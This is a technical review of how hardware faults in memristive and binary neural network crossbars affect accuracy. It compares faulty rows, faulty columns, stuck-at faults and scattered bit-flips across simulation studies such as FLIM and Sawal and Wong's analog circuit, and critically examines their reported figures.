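In a simple chain of layers, each neuron has its own column of weights, and its output feeds one row of the next layer. If neurons switch at a sum of zero, flipping the whole column reverses the neuron's output, which has exactly the same effect on the next layer as flipping that row. This is true for any weights and any input.

Pruning, the removal of unneeded parts of a network, relies on the same link. To remove a neuron, *DepGraph* (2023) deletes its line of weights in one layer and the crossing line in the next. A dead column in one layer exactly matches a dead row in the next only in some networks. If the network sets negative sums to zero and adds no constant, a dead pair of columns outputs zero, the same value a dead row delivers. A binary neuron with a dead column instead outputs a constant +1 or −1, which shifts every sum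 in the next layer by one.

This identity connects the 10 changed signs with the 40. Ten flipped columns reverse 2.5% of the next layer's inputs, which in a random layer of the same size changes about 40 of its outputs. Repeating the calculation gives the number of wrong signs after each layer:

| Layer | 10 flipped columns | 10 flipped rows or 4,000 scattered flips |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty layer | 10 | 40 |
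| The next layer | 40 | 82 |
| The layer after that | 82 | 120 |

Column faults are one layer behind the other two. In a random network, the number of wrong signs keeps rising towards half of all outputs. Training can slow or stop this growth. Bacellar and colleagues describe the growth with a gain per layer. Errors die out if the gain is below 1 and grow exponentially if it is above 1. In their experiments on full-precision networks of one to six layers, deeper networks lost accuracy at lower bit-error rates.

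The identity fails in several common arrangements:

- **Tiles.** If the 1,024 inputs of a layer occupy four tiles of 256 rows, a flipped column in one tile reverses only a quarter of the terms of its output. With $p = 1/4$, the formula for scattered flips gives a wrong sign for a third of random inputs, instead of all of them. Similarly, a flipped row in one tile gives the wrong input to only some of the next layer's outputs. No fault in a whole neuron has this effect.
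- **Skip connections.** These pass a neuron's output to a later layer as well as to the next one. A flipped column reverses both copies, while a flipped row in the next layer affects only one. Bi-Real Net, one of the binary networks in the FLIM experiments of Staudigl and colleagues, has shortcuts of this kind. *DepGraph* finds so many kinds of link between layers that working them out by hand for each network is impractical.
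- **Pooling.** A pooling layer may keep only the largest of four neighbouring sums, such as 3, −1, −5 and −2. The result is 3. Flipping the column before pooling gives −3, 1, 5 and 2, so the result is 5 and the sign is unchanged. Flipping the row after pooling reverses it.
- **Convolution.** A dead column removes a whole feature map, but a dead row usually removes one of several weights for an input channel.

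### Counting lines instead of cells

When a fraction $p$ of a random layer's weights is faulty, flipping whole columns changes the signs of a fraction $p$ of the outputs, while flipping whole rows changes a fraction $(2/\pi)\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is larger for every $p$ between 0 and one half.

A test that compares equal numbers of lines can give the opposite result, because rows and columns may differ in length. If $k$ columns fail, $k$ outputs change. If $k$ rows fail, the number is about

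$$M \, \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{k/N}$$

In their line-fault test, Staudigl and colleagues used an array of 40 rows and 10 columns for each layer and found that faulty columns did more harm than faulty rows. The estimates below assume that each row carries one input and each column produces one output. They are rough because 40 is not a large number of inputs.

| Flipped lines | Flipped weights | Wrong outputs out of 10 |
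|---|---|---|
| 1 row | 10 | about 1 |
| 1 column | 40 | 1 |
| 4 rows | 40 | about 2 |
| 4 columns | 160 | 4 |

Four columns do twice the damage of four rows, but they contain four times as many weights. When the number of flipped weights is equal, at 40, four rows do twice the damage of one column. Staudigl and colleagues consider their result plausible because XNOR operations run in parallel along the columns. The shape of the array is another possible reason.

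Faults along a column can also do more harm in networks with several bits per weight. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) tested this in simulation by applying error patterns measured on real memory chips to the 8-bit weights of a network that classifies small colour photographs and had been trained with random bit errors. With the pattern from a chip whose errors were scattered, the network misclassified 7.04% of pictures when 0.86% of bits were wrong and 9.37% when 2.75% were wrong. With the pattern from a chip whose errors lined up along columns, it misclassified 9.00% when 1.08% of bits were wrong. The paper's explanation is that an aligned fault may hit the most significant bits of many weights at once, which cannot happen in a binary network.

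### Where trained weights depart from the model

Training tends to push sums away from zero, which protects against scattered flips but not against flipped columns. Suppose the sums still follow a bell curve around zero, but with a standard deviation $s$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. The share of outputs that scattered flips change is then

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sqrt{4p(1-p)N}}{(1-2p)\,s}$$

In the 400 by 400 layer, $s = 20$ gives the 10.1% share of changed signs reported earlier. At about $s = 83$ the share falls to 2.5%, the same as for flipped columns, and for larger sums flipped columns change more signs. Which of the two faults changes more signs therefore depends on how far training has spread the sums.

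Buschjäger and colleagues measured such margins in binary networks trained on pictures of clothing. They calculated the share of neuron outputs with a margin of at least 2, did the same for 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and averaged the six shares. In fully connected networks with 128 neurons per layer, the average was 50% after normal training and 65% after training with 30% of the bits flipped.

Trained neurons also switch at a learned threshold instead of zero, as *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) describes. With a threshold of 10, a sum of 4 gives −1, and so does the reversed sum of −4, so a flipped column has no effect on that input. A flipped column exactly reverses the neuron's output, and so exactly matches a flipped row in the next layer, only when the threshold is zero.

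A wrong sign does not necessarily reduce accuracy, and some neurons matter more than others. Buschjäger and colleagues reversed the output of one neuron at a time, which is the same as flipping a column in a layer whose thresholds are zero, and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In fully connected networks with eight neurons per layer, the loss varied between neurons with a standard deviation of about 11% of the original accuracy. With 128 neurons per layer, it was about 0.2%. Reversing some neurons improved accuracy. One faulty column therefore makes little difference in a wide network, but in a small one the damage depends heavily on which column it is.

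Yayla and Kumar cite a failed attempt to make binary networks more error-tolerant by widening the margins of individual neurons. It reportedly failed because a reversed neuron matters only if the error reaches the output layer and changes the winning class. The number of neurons with the wrong sign is therefore not enough to predict accuracy.

Some rows, such as those for the blank corners of a picture, nearly always carry the same value, so the inputs are not coin tosses either. Full-precision weights also differ in size, and a flip in a large one moves the sum further. The square-root formula then no longer applies exactly, but sums with unequal weights remain fairly stable. *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority* proves that if each of the random inputs flips with probability $\epsilon$, the sign changes with probability at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, whatever the weights.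 This bound grows at the same rate as the square-root formula and is tighter than the $\epsilon^{1/4}$ bound that Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm proved in 2001.

### Errors that stay the same

The output of a flipped column is always the opposite of the correct one, so no information is lost. Reversing the signs of the weights in the corresponding row of the next layer corrects the error completely. A dead column loses information, but its constant output adds a fixed amount to each sum in the next layer, and changing the threshold can cancel that amount.

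Permanent scattered flips also stay in the same place, but whether they make a given output wrong depends on the input, so no single reversal can correct the errors. Further training can still adapt the network, since the faulty weight matrix is the same each time. Sawal and Wong demonstrated a simple form of this on a simulated analog circuit with a large circular patch of dead cells. They trained a small second network on the circuit's ten output voltages, and the share of handwritten digits recognised correctly rose from 48% to 85%. The voltages evidently still contained information that is lost by choosing only the highest one.

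Such learning works only while the faults stay where they are. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, a network trained on one fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of its bits misclassified 7.4% of pictures when its bits had that pattern, but 61.6% when they had random patterns of errors at the same rate. In a related test, removing some of the faults, so that only 1% of bits were faulty, raised the error from 7.9% to 14.1%, although the remaining faults were all part of the pattern the network had trained on.

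A broken wire is permanent, whereas many bit-flips last for only one read of the memory. An experiment that compares permanent line faults with temporary scattered flips, and allows the network to retrain, therefore varies both the position and duration of the faults.

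## Faulty rows, faulty columns and bit-flips in a binary network

Only one published experiment appears to have put scattered bit-flips, faulty rows and faulty columns into the same binary network. Staudigl and colleagues ran it on FLIM ("faulty logic-in-memory"), a simulator they presented at the 2023 Design Automation Conference. Faulty columns did more harm than faulty rows. Whether this result would hold on other crossbars depends on how the simulator counts rows and columns and where it inserts the faults.

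### X-Fault, the slower predecessor

A year earlier, the same group had built X-Fault, which simulates logic-in-memory one memristor at a time. It takes a trained binary network, translates its convolutional and dense layers into write, read and logic instructions for a crossbar, and tracks every voltage pulse on the rows and columns. A simulated memristor can have one of five faults. It can be stuck, or a write can leave its old value unchanged. A read can flip its state but return the right value, flip its state and return the wrong value, or return the wrong value without changing its state.

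Staudigl and colleagues first tested single logic gates. The three read faults made the XNOR gate give the wrong output in 38% to 50% of cases, and a stuck memristor did so in 44%. The figures were the same for the IMPLY and MAGIC versions of the gate.

They then injected faults into a binary network that reads handwritten digits, using only part of the test images. Accuracy dropped considerably even at low injection rates. This is not surprising, because when 5% of memristors are stuck, about 19% of gates contain at least one of them. If those gates give the wrong output 44% of the time, about 8% of all XNOR results are wrong. By the formula for scattered flips, that changes about 18% of the outputs of a random layer, and the errors then pass through the remaining layers.

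At higher rates, accuracy "reaches a plateau at around 15%" with both kinds of gate. Staudigl and colleagues do not specify whether 15% is the accuracy or the injection rate. If it is the accuracy, the network did little better than guessing among ten digits, which succeeds 10% of the time. With MAGIC gates, failed writes cut accuracy to roughly 20% at every rate tested.

They called this simulation preliminary. X-Fault was too slow for larger networks, and it placed faults only in random memristors, not in whole rows or columns.

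### How FLIM inserts a fault

FLIM is faster because it does not simulate individual memristors. Staudigl and colleagues estimated X-Fault's running time from five images and found FLIM 66,754 times faster on a graphics processor. It inserts faults in four steps:

1. A separate program, the fault generator, creates the two-dimensional fault mask, with 1s at random positions or along whole rows and columns. Stuck-at faults have their own mask.
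2. From the size of the crossbar, the generator calculates how many XNOR operations can run in parallel, at four memristors each. It also counts the operations each layer needs and assigns masks to the layers. Only convolutional layers and fully binary dense layers get masks, because ordinary digital circuits do the rest.
3. The generator flattens each mask into a list and saves it with the name of its layer and the type of fault. The same file works for any dataset.
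4. When the network runs, each layer first calculates its correct result, called the feature map. The program adjusts the length of the list to the number of images and the size of the input, and combines it with the feature map by one more XNOR operation.

The faults therefore never touch the stored weights. The last step can only reverse a value or leave it as it is.

It is less clear whether the step reverses single XNOR results or their sums. Staudigl and colleagues describe their faults as acting on single XNOR operations, but a feature map normally contains sums of many XNOR results. One wrong XNOR result changes a sum of 40 by only 2, while reversing the sum itself gives −40.

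If FLIM reverses finished sums, scattered faults no longer spread small errors over every output. A 10% rate of scattered faults and one faulty column out of ten then both reverse a tenth of the layer's outputs, and differ only in which outputs they reverse. Staudigl and colleagues checked FLIM's fault distribution and mapping against X-Fault, but they do not describe the check in enough detail to show whether FLIM reverses finished sums.

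FLIM's generator marks faulty rows and columns in the bit-flip mask, which inverts every result on those lines, whereas a broken wire would usually give a constant value.

### Results on handwritten digits

Staudigl and colleagues trained a binary version of LeNet on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network is small, with three convolutional layers that extract visual features and two dense layers that classify them. Without faults, it recognised 97.62% of the digits.

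The researchers gave each layer its own crossbar, varied the injection rate, and ran every setting 100 times, placing the faults at random each time. Most results are accuracy curves, one per layer.

Stuck-at faults reduced accuracy more than bit-flips in every layer, and by almost the same amount in nearly all layers. The damage from bit-flips depended on the layer's depth, and the convolutional layers seemed more sensitive than the dense ones. In *ZOBNN*, a later test of flips in stored parameters, the convolutional layers were the least sensitive because all their parameters were binary.

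Staudigl and colleagues also tested dynamic faults, which occur only on every n-th operation. Accuracy returned to about its original value once a fault occurred only on every fourth XNOR, and so produced a quarter as many wrong results as a fault that occurs every time.

In the line-fault test on 40×10 crossbars, faulty columns reduced accuracy more than faulty rows did. The loss again depended on the depth of the faulty layer, and accuracy fell almost linearly with the number of faults in the last dense layer.

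They do not explain the straight line, but the number of classes may. The last layer has ten outputs, one score for each digit. Suppose FLIM reverses finished scores, and the ten columns of the mask line up with the ten digits. A faulty column then reverses the score of one digit, so the network misclassifies nearly every picture of that digit, which is about a tenth of all pictures. Each additional faulty column adds about another tenth. The loss can be larger, because a reversed low score may exceed the correct digit's score in other pictures.

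If the program writes out the mask row by row and repeats it along the scores of successive pictures, a faulty row would affect all ten scores of one picture in every 40. Reversing all ten scores puts the least likely digit first, so the network would get nearly all of those pictures wrong, or about 2.5% of all pictures for each faulty row. Accuracy would fall roughly linearly with the number of faulty rows or columns, and a faulty column would be at least four times as harmful as a faulty row.

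This is a conjecture, since Staudigl and colleagues do not describe how the mask lines up with the outputs, but it shows that the shape of the mask alone could explain the finding about columns.

### Comparing rows and columns of different lengths

The meaning of "40×10" is uncertain too. The usual order puts rows first, which gives 40 rows and 10 columns, but Staudigl and colleagues do not say so. Nor do they say whether they are counting XNOR results or memristors. The mapping step calculates the number of parallel operations from the crossbar's dimensions at four memristors each, which suggests memristors. The number of results on a line depends on the answer:

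| Possible meaning of 40×10 | Results in one row | Results in one column |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rows and 10 columns of XNOR results | 10 | 40 |
| 10 rows and 40 columns of XNOR results | 40 | 10 |
| 40 rows and 10 columns of memristors, with each gate inside one column | 10 | 10 |
| 40 rows and 10 columns of memristors, with each gate inside one row | 2 | 40 |

The estimates in the previous section assumed the first of these meanings, under which a faulty column can do more damage than a faulty row because it is four times as long. If rows and columns each hold 10 results, faulty columns are also more harmful per result. If a column holds 10 results and a row holds 40, faulty columns did more damage with a quarter as many wrong results. The published finding therefore doesn't establish whether faulty columns or faulty rows do more harm per faulty cell.

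Staudigl and colleagues' explanation, that XNOR operations run in parallel along the columns, fits the layout in *X-Fault*, where a third column receives the results of two others. All rows carry out their gates at the same time, so if the third column fails, all 40 gates lose their output. A failed row spoils only the gates in that row.

A faulty column is likely to do more damage because it takes part in more operations, but a designer can also turn the gates by 90 degrees. *Efficient Error-Correcting-Code Mechanism for High-Throughput Memristive Processing-in-Memory* (2021) explains that a MAGIC gate can lie within a row and run in many rows at once, or lie within a column and run in many columns at once. *The Bitlet Model* (2021) shows both arrangements for the basic NOR gate. When the gates lie within columns, one row holds the outputs of all the parallel gates, so a fault in that row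 would do more damage than a faulty column.

The crossbar was also very small, with 40 rows and ten columns, so a single faulty column affects 10% of the array and a single faulty row affects 2.5%. In a tile of 256 by 256 cells, one row or column is 0.4% of the array. By share of the array, the mildest column fault in the experiment was equivalent to about 26 faulty columns in such a tile.

A fairer comparison would use the same number of faulty results for each fault type, in the same layer of the same network. On a mask of 40 rows and 10 columns, for example, it could compare one faulty column, four faulty rows, and 40 scattered faulty entries. FLIM can create all three masks, but Staudigl and colleagues do not report this comparison. They plot accuracy against the injection rate for scattered faults, but do not give the size of the crossbar in that test.

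### Why stuck-at faults did more harm than bit-flips

A stuck-at fault is masked when the cell is stuck at the correct value, whereas a bit-flip always changes the value. Malhotra and Gupta, in *Fault Tolerant In-Memory Computing based on Emerging Technologies*, note that the weights of binary networks are split about evenly between +1 and −1, so about half of the stuck cells should be harmless. The same holds for XNOR results if +1 and −1 are equally common. If 10% of the results were stuck, about 5% would be wrong, but if 10% were flipped, all of those would be wrong. Staudigl and colleagues nevertheless found that stuck-at faults did more harm.

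The same procedure generates the masks for stuck-at faults and bit-flips, and FLIM adjusts the length of both before applying them. So the difference in the experiment is not due to stuck-at faults being permanent and many bit-flips being temporary.

One possible cause is that stuck results push every sum in the same direction. In the random layer with 400 inputs, if 40 of the XNOR results are stuck at +1, they always add 40 to the sum, while the other 360 typically add between −19 and +19. About 98% of the outputs are then +1 whatever the input, so nearly half of them are wrong.

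| Fault in 10% of the XNOR results | Outputs with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| Half stuck at +1, half stuck at −1 | about 10% |
| Flipped | about 20% |
| All stuck at +1 | about 48% |

Stuck-at faults are therefore much worse than flips if nearly all of them have the same value, and about half as bad if the two values are balanced. Faults stuck mostly at one value would also fit the finding that stuck-at faults damage almost all layers equally, because they would make a layer give nearly the same output for every picture, and such a layer passes on very little information wherever it is in the network. Staudigl and colleagues do not report which values their faulty elements were stuck at, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

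Stuck weights should not have this effect. A weight stuck at +1 still multiplies its input, so its contribution changes sign with the input, and the contributions of many such weights mostly cancel if the inputs are balanced. About half of stuck weights are stuck at the wrong value, and these act like flipped weights. The ranking of stuck-at faults and bit-flips in FLIM may therefore not hold for a crossbar whose faults are in the stored weights.

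How FLIM applies its masks is also unclear. Staudigl and colleagues describe a single operation for both kinds of fault, an XNOR between the mask and the feature map. An XNOR with a fixed bit either keeps a value or reverses it, so the result still changes when the value changes, whereas a stuck result must stay the same. The program must therefore do something more to simulate a stuck-at fault, and the difference in accuracy may depend on that step. For example, if the program replaced whole sums with a fixed number, the one-sided push inside each sum would not occur.

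### Larger networks and later experiments

Staudigl and colleagues also injected scattered faults into the nine ImageNet networks mentioned earlier, which have 5 million to 62 million parameters and are each 90% to 97% binary. Stuck-at faults again reduced accuracy more than bit-flips, so that ranking is not specific to LeNet or handwritten digits.

Two of the networks needed a slightly different mask because their convolutions are not strictly binary. Bi-Real Net passes real numbers through its shortcuts, and XNOR-Net multiplies the weights of each channel by a scaling factor. Reversing a value that contains such numbers can cause a larger or smaller error than reversing a purely binary result, so the same injection rate can damage the sums by different amounts.

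They did not inject faulty rows or columns into any of the nine. The comparison of line faults therefore comes from one small network with ten classes, and it does not show how much a single faulty line matters in a layer with hundreds of channels. Buschjäger and colleagues found that reversing one neuron hardly affected accuracy in wide layers. This suggests that one faulty column would also matter less in a wide layer, at least if the column belonged to a single neuron.

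Most later experiments have also placed faults at random positions. Malhotra and Gupta scattered stuck-at faults uniformly over binary versions of ResNet-18, at rates of up to 10%. They trained the networks on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged 100 runs for each rate. A repair method recovered up to 10.55% accuracy, so the faults must have reduced accuracy by at least that much, although about half of them should have been harmless. Because they placed the faults in stored weights rather than XNOR results, the study is useful evidence that scattered stuck cells matter, but it included no faulty rows or columns.

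*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) concerns a different kind of hardware, a programmable chip called an FPGA. The experiments flipped single bits in the memory that configures the chip and in the flip-flops that hold values during a calculation. Such a fault can alter the circuit itself, but it does not correspond directly to a broken crossbar row.

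In 2026, Bacellar and colleagues still called evaluating word-line failures, stuck cells and other correlated faults "an important extension" of their work on independent flips. They expect low precision and sparse connections to help against these faults too, if the faults are local and bounded. However, they caution that their formulas can underestimate the chance of an error that affects a whole layer.

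A test on physical arrays may be more feasible now than it was in 2023. *Towards trustworthy neuromorphic computing* (Staudigl, 2025) presents the NeuroBreakoutBoard, an instrument that can run in-memory operations on real memristive crossbars. An experimenter could disconnect a row or column on such a board and record whether its results become inverted, as FLIM assumes, or constant.

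## Row, column and other fault patterns in a simulated analog circuit

In FLIM, a faulty line reverses results, whereas in an analog array it changes the current at the bottom of a column by an amount that depends on what happens to both cells of each pair. In 2024, Sawal and Wong simulated a complete digit-reading circuit and damaged its first array in several shapes, including rows and columns. *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (Sawal and Wong, 2025) extended the tests to all four arrays of the same circuit.

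### The circuit

The network classifies 8×8-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. It has 64 inputs, one per pixel, hidden layers of 50, 20 and 8 neurons, and ten outputs. Sawal and Wong trained it in software on 1,617 pictures and tested it on another 180, of which it classified 174 (96.67%) correctly. They then translated its weights into conductances. Each array has one row for each neuron in the preceding layer, plus a row for a constant input (the bias) that shifts each neuron's threshold.

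| Array | Rows | Column pairs | Cell pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65 | 50 | 3,250 |
| Second | 51 | 20 | 1,020 |
| Third | 21 | 8 | 168 |
| Last | 9 | 10 | 90 |

Signals stay analog between the arrays. Comparators subtract the two currents of each column pair, rectifiers set negative results to zero, and the resulting voltages drive the rows of the next array. The circuit's answer is the digit with the highest output voltage. Spectre, a commercial circuit simulator, simulated the circuit using a model of a hafnium-oxide cell whose conductance depends on the gap in its filament. The conductance ranges from 4.4 microsiemens at the widest gap to 1.8 millisiemens at the narrowest, a factor of about 400. In each pair of cells, the reference cell stays at the widest gap and the other carries the weight.

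The work grew out of an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Effect of ReRAM Neuromorphic Circuit Array Variation and Fault on Inference Accuracy* (Quibuyen, Jiao and Wong, 2022), which simulated stuck-off faults of various shapes and, separately, random drift in the cells' gaps. Sawal and Wong added stuck-on faults in 2024.

### Six shapes of damage

The 2024 tests used circles, rings, rows, columns and "circle-complements", in which only a central disc of the array still works. The 2025 tests added a checkerboard of alternating good and bad pairs. All the shapes sit at the centre of the array, and the radii below are fractions of its width, so a radius of 0.5 reaches from the centre to the edge. The last column is calculated from these dimensions, assuming for rows and columns that the largest sizes belong to the first array.

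| Shape | Sizes in 2025 | Share of the array |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | radius 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3%, 13%, 28%, 50% |
| Ring | outer radius 0.5, inner 0.4, 0.36, 0.32, 0.28 | 28%, 38%, 46%, 54% |
| Circle-complement | working disc of radius 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 50%, 72%, 87%, 97% |
| Rows | 1 to 13 neighbouring rows | 1.5% to 20% |
| Columns | 1 to 10 neighbouring column pairs | 2% to 20% |
| Checkerboard | fixed | 50% |

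Sawal and Wong say that every shape except the checkerboard covers about 10 to 40% of the array, but that range doesn't fit the geometry. The mismatch is worst for the circle-complements, since even the mildest disables half the array. They also say that a circle of radius 0.1 covers 12.5% of the first array, or about 400 pairs, but that is the area of a circle of radius 0.2. According to a note to their table, the radii are measured against half the array's smaller dimension, which would reduce the area of every circle by another factor of four.

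These mistakes have less effect on the accuracy curves, because the program counted the damaged pairs on the actual grid, but they are a significant problem for anyone repeating the experiment from the description.

In 2025 Sawal and Wong simulated 84 faulty circuits: five shapes in four sizes and four arrays, plus the checkerboard in each array. They ran all 1,797 pictures through each one, including those the network had trained on. They tried only one placement for each combination of shape, size and array, so we can't tell from the results how much the position of a faulty line matters. It probably matters a lot. If the pixels fill the rows of the first array line by line, the middle row corresponds to a pixel at the left or right edge of the picture, where there is seldom any ink, so a dead row there may not reduce accuracy at all. In the last array, the middle columns correspond to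 the digits 4 and 5, if the digits are in order.

### Dead pairs in the first array

The 2024 tests plotted accuracy against the number of damaged pairs, so that different fault shapes could be compared. For most shapes, accuracy stayed above 90% until about 300 of the 3,250 pairs, roughly 10% of the array, were dead, and then fell steeply. Accuracy was 47.78% with a stuck-off circle whose radius was 36.5% of the array, which by geometry covers about 42% of it.

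Three hundred pairs fill six of the 65 rows, or between four and five of the 50 column pairs. The circuit could therefore lose about six pixels, or four or five neurons in its first hidden layer, and still classify nine in ten digits correctly. The difference between 96.67% and 90% is twelve of the 180 test pictures, so small differences between the fault shapes below this point mean little.

Stuck-on and stuck-off faults did the same damage because Sawal and Wong gave both cells of a damaged pair the same conductance, so their currents cancel in either case. With 0.1 volt on the row, each cell sends 180 microamperes into its column if both are stuck on and 0.44 microamperes if both are stuck off.

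The equality depends on accurate subtraction, however. If all 65 pairs in a column pair are stuck on and every row is at 0.1 volt, each column carries 11.7 milliamperes. If the circuit then reads one of the two currents 1% too low, the error is 117 microamperes, about two-thirds of what the largest possible weight would contribute. With all the cells stuck off, the same 1% misreading causes an error of only 0.3 microamperes. Real chips have imperfect amplifiers and voltage drops along the wires, so stuck-on lines would probably do more harm in them than stuck-off ones, even when both cells in each pair fail the same way.

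### Pairs whose two cells fail differently

Sawal and Wong also tested a circular patch of damaged cell pairs in which the two cells of each pair had different conductances. Accuracy fell below 60% when both conductances were within the normal range, but stayed high when they were below 4.4 microsiemens, because the difference between two very small conductances is small.

A pair that fails unequally becomes a strong weight that the network never learned. Consider a weight of +0.1 on a scale where the largest is 1:

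| State of the pair | Resulting weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both cells stuck at the same value | 0 | 0.1 |
| Weight cell stuck on, reference stuck off | +1 | 0.9 |
| Weight cell stuck off, reference stuck on | −1 | 1.1 |

Since trained weights cluster around zero, most unequal failures cause errors near the full range, while most equal failures cause small ones.

The size of the patch is also uncertain. Sawal and Wong say that its diameter is 10% of the array's size and that it covers about 10% of the pairs, but a circle of that diameter would cover only 0.8% of the array, or about 26 pairs. If the patch did cover 10% of the pairs, its diameter was about 36% of the array's width. The conclusion holds either way, because equal failure of about 300 pairs usually reduced accuracy by less than 7 percentage points, while unequal failure of at most about 325 pairs reduced it by more than 36.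 If the patch covered only 26 pairs, the contrast is far greater.

A test of scattered faults in a different network gave a similar result. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNet-20, a network that classifies small colour photographs, in four bits and replaced randomly chosen weights with either zero or the largest positive or negative value. Without faults, the network misclassified 7.99% of the pictures. To keep the error below 10%, it could tolerate about 1% of weights at zero, but less than 0.1% at the extreme values. The value a faulty pair takes therefore makes a large difference whether the faults are scattered or lie in one patch.

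If every cell failed independently at the rates from the early test chip, 9.04% stuck off and 1.75% stuck on, about 20% of pairs would contain a stuck cell. Only one of the two cells would be stuck in 94% of those pairs. Both would be stuck at the same value in about 4%, and at opposite values in between 1 and 2%. Equal failure is thus rare among scattered faults, but it is a reasonable model of damage that affects a whole region, such as the uneven etching that Sawal and Wong have in mind, or of a broken row wire, which cuts off both cells of every pair on it. *STAR* (Khan, Han and Sengupta, 2026), which presents a method for retraining damaged arrays, instead models ageing as faults in individual cells.

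When only one cell sticks, stuck-on and stuck-off faults are no longer equivalent. A stuck-off cell either changes nothing or sets the weight to zero, while a stuck-on cell can move the weight by up to the full range. The finding that the two faults are equally harmful is therefore compatible with the results of Xiong and colleagues, whose spiking network was damaged far more by 0.8% of cells stuck on than by 10% stuck off.

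Sawal and Wong disable a column pair, which is two neighbouring wires. The most obvious physical failure is a single broken wire, which disables only the plus or only the minus cells. Neither study includes this case.

### The same shapes in all four arrays

In their 2025 tests, Sawal and Wong returned to equal failure throughout. Circles and rows reduced accuracy most steeply in the last array, while rings and circle-complements did more harm in the first. Sawal and Wong attribute the damage in the last array to a direct effect on the scores of particular digits, and the damage in the first to errors that spread through all the later layers.

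The circuit's layout explains the row result. Each row of the last array carries the output of one of eight neurons, or the constant input, to all ten digits. Losing a neuron's row therefore removes one of the eight values computed from the picture. One row is also 11% of the last array but 1.5% of the first, which is 36 times larger.

Faults with the same effect can damage different numbers of pairs. Because of the link between neighbouring layers described earlier, a dead column pair in the third array gives the same ten scores as a dead row for the same neuron in the last array, but the column fault counts as 21 damaged pairs and the row fault as 10. Plotting results against the number of damaged pairs therefore makes the last array look about twice as sensitive as the third.

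The comparison for circle-complements is weak because the faults cover so much of the array. With a working disc of radius 0.1, only about 3% of the array still functions. In the last array that is about three pairs out of 90, so at most a few digits can have a score above zero. In the first array, a few neurons still respond to a handful of pixels. Either circuit is close to useless, so a difference in accuracy between them is little evidence of which array is more sensitive to ordinary damage.

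### How a 6 becomes a 7

In the last array, each column pair produces the score of one digit, so a fault can be traced to the wrong answer. A fault lowers the correct digit's score when the dead pairs were contributing current in its favour, and raises a wrong digit's score when they were contributing current against it.

Sawal and Wong illustrate both with a picture of a 6. In the healthy circuit, the difference between the two currents for 7 is negative, so the rectifier sets that score to zero, and 6 has the highest score. When they disable a circle covering 20% of the array, including parts of the columns for 6 and 7, the score for 6 drops. In the column pair for 7, one of the disabled pairs of cells had carried currents of 28.69 and 391.94, which strongly lowered the score for 7. Once both cells stick at the same value, each carries 28.69, and the pair no longer lowers the score. The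 score for 7 rises above the score for 6, and the circuit classifies the picture as a 7.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the combination is so harmful. Suppose three rows contribute to each score:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 6, healthy | +5 | +4 | −1 | 8 |
| Digit 7, healthy | +6 | −9 | +1 | 0 (from −2) |
| Digit 6, row 2 dead | +5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
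| Digit 7, row 2 dead | +6 | 0 | +1 | 7 |

If only the pair for 6 in row 2 fails, 6 still wins by 4 to 0. If only the pair for 7 fails, 6 wins by 8 to 7. If both fail, 7 wins. A dead row affects all ten digits at once, and a circular fault affects several neighbouring digits.

A completely dead column pair gives its digit a score of zero for every picture. That digit cannot beat any digit with a positive score, so the fault can only cause errors on pictures of that digit. If the ten digits are equally common, one dead column pair in the last array should leave accuracy at about 87%, and four should leave it at about 58%. A dead pair would not make the circuit read a 6 as a 7 by raising the 7's score, but a partly dead column could, and a circular fault pattern leaves its columns partly working.

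When Sawal and Wong enlarge the circle to 30% of the array, the reading changes from 7 to 8. They attribute this to damage in the columns for 8, which they say further weakens the score for 6. But by their own equation, a fault in one column pair cannot change the score of another. The larger circle more likely removes some of the current against 8, as the smaller one did with 7, and perhaps more of the current in favour of 6.

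### The missing comparison with scattered faults

Both studies compare dead lines with other fault shapes, but neither compares them with the same number of dead pairs scattered at random. In the first array, 300 scattered dead pairs would remove about six of the 65 inputs to each of the 50 neurons, a different six for each neuron. Six dead rows remove the same six inputs from every neuron, while four or five dead column pairs silence four or five neurons and leave the others intact. The calculation for random layers given earlier suggests that dead rows and scattered dead weights should do about equal damage to the layer's outputs, but nobody has checked this on the circuit. Sawal and Wong's program reads the type, position and size of the defect from a settings file, so adding a random pattern with the same number of dead pairs, repeated over many draws, would be a small change.

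The checkerboard's regularity makes it a poor substitute for random faults, even though it spreads the dead pairs evenly. A picture line has eight pixels, an even number, so with the pixels in order, half of the neurons in the first hidden layer receive only the odd vertical stripes of the picture and the other half only the even ones. Random faults in half of the pairs would leave each neuron with pixels scattered across the whole picture.

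Results from other simulations cannot fill the gap, because they change the network and the type of fault along with the positions. *XBTorch* (2026), a software framework for simulating crossbars, includes a test in which 20% of the devices are stuck high or low, and accuracy falls below 40% before any repair. Sawal and Wong found 48% accuracy with roughly 42% of the first array dead. The difference doesn't show that scattered faults are much worse than a patch, because the stuck devices are single cells, many of them presumably paired with a working cell, while every dead pair in the patch has a weight of exactly zero.

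The network is also tiny, with 4,528 weights and only eight neurons in its last hidden layer, so losing any one of those neurons is serious.

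## How the position of the faulty layer changes the loss

The hidden layers of Sawal and Wong's circuit have 50, 20 and 8 neurons, so one dead neuron removes 2% of the first, 5% of the second and 12.5% of the third. Many networks narrow towards the output in this way, which can make their later layers more fragile. The effect of a fault also depends on whether the layer is at either end of the network, where layers have special roles, on how many later layers the error passes through, and on whether the layer is convolutional, since a convolutional layer uses each weight many times per picture.

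### Narrow layers

Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026), in *ARMOR-IMC*, damaged equal-sized pieces of different layers. Their simulated network, which reads handwritten digits, has 400 inputs, layers of 120 and 84 neurons, and ten outputs. They divided the weights into tiles of 32 by 32 cells, flipped between 50% and 90% of the cells in one tile at a time, and ran 100 images through the damaged network. Without faults, the network recognised 69% of the digits.

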